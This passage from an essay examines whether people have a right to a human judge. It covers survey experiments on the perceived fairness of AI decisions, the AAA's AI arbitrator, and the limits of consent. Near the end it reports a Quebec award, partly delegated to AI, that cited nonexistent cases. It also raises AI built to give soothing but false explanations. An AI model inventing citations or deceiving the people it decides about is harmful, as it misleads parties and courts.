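Delay and arbitrariness can offend dignity too. In the Dutch benefits scandal, human decision-makers rejected the mother of five's objection more than five years after demanding the money. The European right to a fair trial includes judgment within a reasonable time, and Górski expects AI to help with that. Bail decisions in Harris County varied widely between magistrates, and a defendant whose freedom depends on who is on duty can fairly say that nobody has treated him as an individual.

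Supporters of human judges can answer that the state should hire more judges and train them better. That is the right answer if the state will do it, but otherwise a ban on AI judges also harms people, because some wait years for a hearing.

### How fair people find an AI judge

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to examine whether the public shares the objection to AI judges. They recruited 1,710 people in September 2020 and 5,086 in March 2021, in samples meant to represent the US population. Each participant read one story in which the decision went against John Smith, aged 25. In the first experiment, he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second experiment used only the bail story.

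The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. In the story, when the algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The researchers described the algorithm as able to assess his credibility and emotions, and both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the average by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. In both, a hearing raised it by about 0.3 points, and so did an understandable decision. The published estimates for the second experiment imply these averages:

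| | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a hearing and an understandable decision can offset the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. This is true only if the human judge does not offer the same things. People rated an algorithm that provided both about as fair as a human who provided neither, but when both kinds of judge held a hearing, the gap was no smaller than when neither did. A court that already hears people in person would therefore lose perceived fairness by switching to AI, even if the AI held hearings. Switching might not reduce perceived fairness in a court like those in Utah, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, if the AI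 provided a hearing and an understandable decision.

"Understandable" also had a narrow meaning. In the story, it meant that a flowchart let anyone work out how much each factor had counted. The judge gave no reasons, so courts can learn little from the result about the value of a written judgment.

The researchers then estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the effect and doubts about its thoroughness for 27.3%. The belief that it had not understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and the belief that he had not been able to make his case for only 2.0%. These shares rest on a strong assumption that the researchers cannot verify from the data. If the shares are roughly right, the public's worry is closer to Huq's concern with the quality of decisions than to Waldron's concern with being heard. But the participants were reading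 about somebody else, and a person facing prison might care more about being understood.

Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, when few people had argued with a machine. Later work has looked more at AI that helps a person. The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) reports that people find AI more acceptable when it gathers initial information. In another online experiment, on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, participants rated decisions as fairest when a person used an algorithm's prediction and stayed closely involved, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone.

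### What the ratings leave open

Perceived fairness matters, partly because people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair, but it does not determine what a court owes a defendant. Chen and colleagues point out that a government could design AI to feel fair without being fair, for instance by holding long hearings that never change the outcome or giving soothing but false explanations. John might leave such a hearing satisfied even though the court had wronged him.

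The public can also prefer one kind of judge without good reason. If a survey found that people trusted male judges more than female ones, that would not justify giving defendants a right to a male judge. Someone who claims a right to a human judge has to show that the preference for humans reflects something people are owed.

The ratings also reflect more than whether the judge was human. In the first experiment, participants gave an average rating of 4.42 to an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence for manslaughter, and 3.59 to a human arbitrator who refused the camera refund. Perhaps they distrusted private arbitration, or thought John was right about the smudge on the lens. Few people would conclude from these ratings that a manslaughter defendant needs a human judge less than a customer seeking a refund does.

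### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree to accept the decision of someone they choose. It offers the most favourable conditions for AI, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, has designed a system around them. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool became available that November for construction disputes between two parties. There are no live witnesses, and both sides must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

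1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties confirm that the summary is accurate.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the file.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

The second step could catch an omission like the one in the imagined summary of Blanca's account. According to the American Arbitration Association's current product page, *AI Arbitrator*, parties may also correct the AI's analysis of the issues. They do not see the draft award, though. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards, so the AI may reproduce whatever habits those arbitrators had.

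Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. No later count seems to have been published by early December. The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions that come 20–25% faster. It gave similar figures before the launch, based on early testing. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, it also said that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. There is little reason to rely on these estimates until there are finished cases.

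Reluctance may fade as people get used to AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) describes a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. But people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and the association has a product to promote.

### How much consent settles

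Consent answers the four arguments to different degrees, and much less well when the state is expelling someone:

| Argument | Two building firms that chose the AI arbitrator | A man the state wants to expel |
|---|---|---|
| Not a mere object | Mostly answered, since they chose the procedure | Unanswered, since he had no choice |
| Heard with understanding | Partly answered, since they gave up a hearing and can correct the summary | Unanswered, and he may need to explain himself in person |
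| Role reversal | Barely applies, since the arbitrator's power comes from their contract | Applies, though a citizen judge meets it imperfectly |
| Someone answers | Depends on the human review, not on consent | Depends on the human review, with far more at stake |

Consent does not always remove an affront to dignity. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on a show in which customers threw a man with dwarfism, although he wanted to keep the job. Two firms arguing over an unpaid invoice risk no such affront. They could agree to settle it by tossing a coin, so it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to choose an AI.

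However, it matters what the parties agreed to. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the sole arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. According to Gowling WLG, the award cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that did not exist. The ruling rests on the principle that "he who decides must hear" (Sookman, 2026). Parties who select an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide. Unlike the Quebec parties, the AAA's customers would know they were choosing AI.

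The ruling still raises a problem of detection for the AAA. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI if there were no invented citations. The AAA's customers have the same problem with the human reviewer, because they never see the draft and cannot tell whether he rewrote half of it or signed it after ten minutes. The AAA makes him responsible for the award, but its published answers do not specify how much of the original file he must read. It could reduce this doubt by showing the parties the draft with the final award, or by publishing how often arbitrators change the outcome.

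Consent would also mean less if the AAA extended the tool to consumer and employment disputes, as it expects to do eventually. In Chen and colleagues' camera story, the shop's terms of purchase required John to go to arbitration. A customer who clicks "accept" on such terms, or an employee who signs a standard contract because she needs the job, has agreed to the AI arbitrator in a much weaker sense than a building firm with a lawyer.

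### Why prison and expulsion differ

A state could try to bring consent into criminal justice by letting defendants choose between an AI and a human judge. Suppose it offered a man in custody an AI bail decision tomorrow or a human hearing in three weeks. He would probably choose the AI, but mainly to avoid three weeks in a cell that the state put him in. The offer might still be better for him than no offer, but the choice would be fair only if the human hearing came nearly as soon.

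In the expulsion case, even the man's free choice to give up a human judge would not be enough, because his wife and children would lose him too and they have not agreed to this. The case also depends less on documents than a claim for unpaid building work often does. The official has to decide how much the family's loss matters and how far to trust a prediction that the man will rob again, and the man's account of how he has changed may affect both judgements.

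Unlike a bail decision or a ruling in a building dispute, a criminal sentence blames the offender on behalf of the community, as well as detaining him. Some people think only a member of the community can do this. If so, an AI shouldn't pass sentence even if it can calculate the right one. One reply is that the blame comes from the criminal law, which elected representatives wrote, and that the judge only applies it. That reply works best for offences with fixed penalties, because when a judge chooses between five and fifteen years, as in the manslaughter story, much of the blame lies in that choice.

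A narrower right would avoid some of these problems. AI could be allowed to release a defendant or let a foreign national stay, while only a human could order imprisonment or expulsion. People would get favourable decisions quickly, and anyone who stood to lose his liberty or his home would still face a human judge. Victims might object that a machine had disregarded their safety, so prosecutors would need a right of appeal to a human. The judge would also know that the AI had not released the remaining defendants, and might find it hard to consider their cases afresh.
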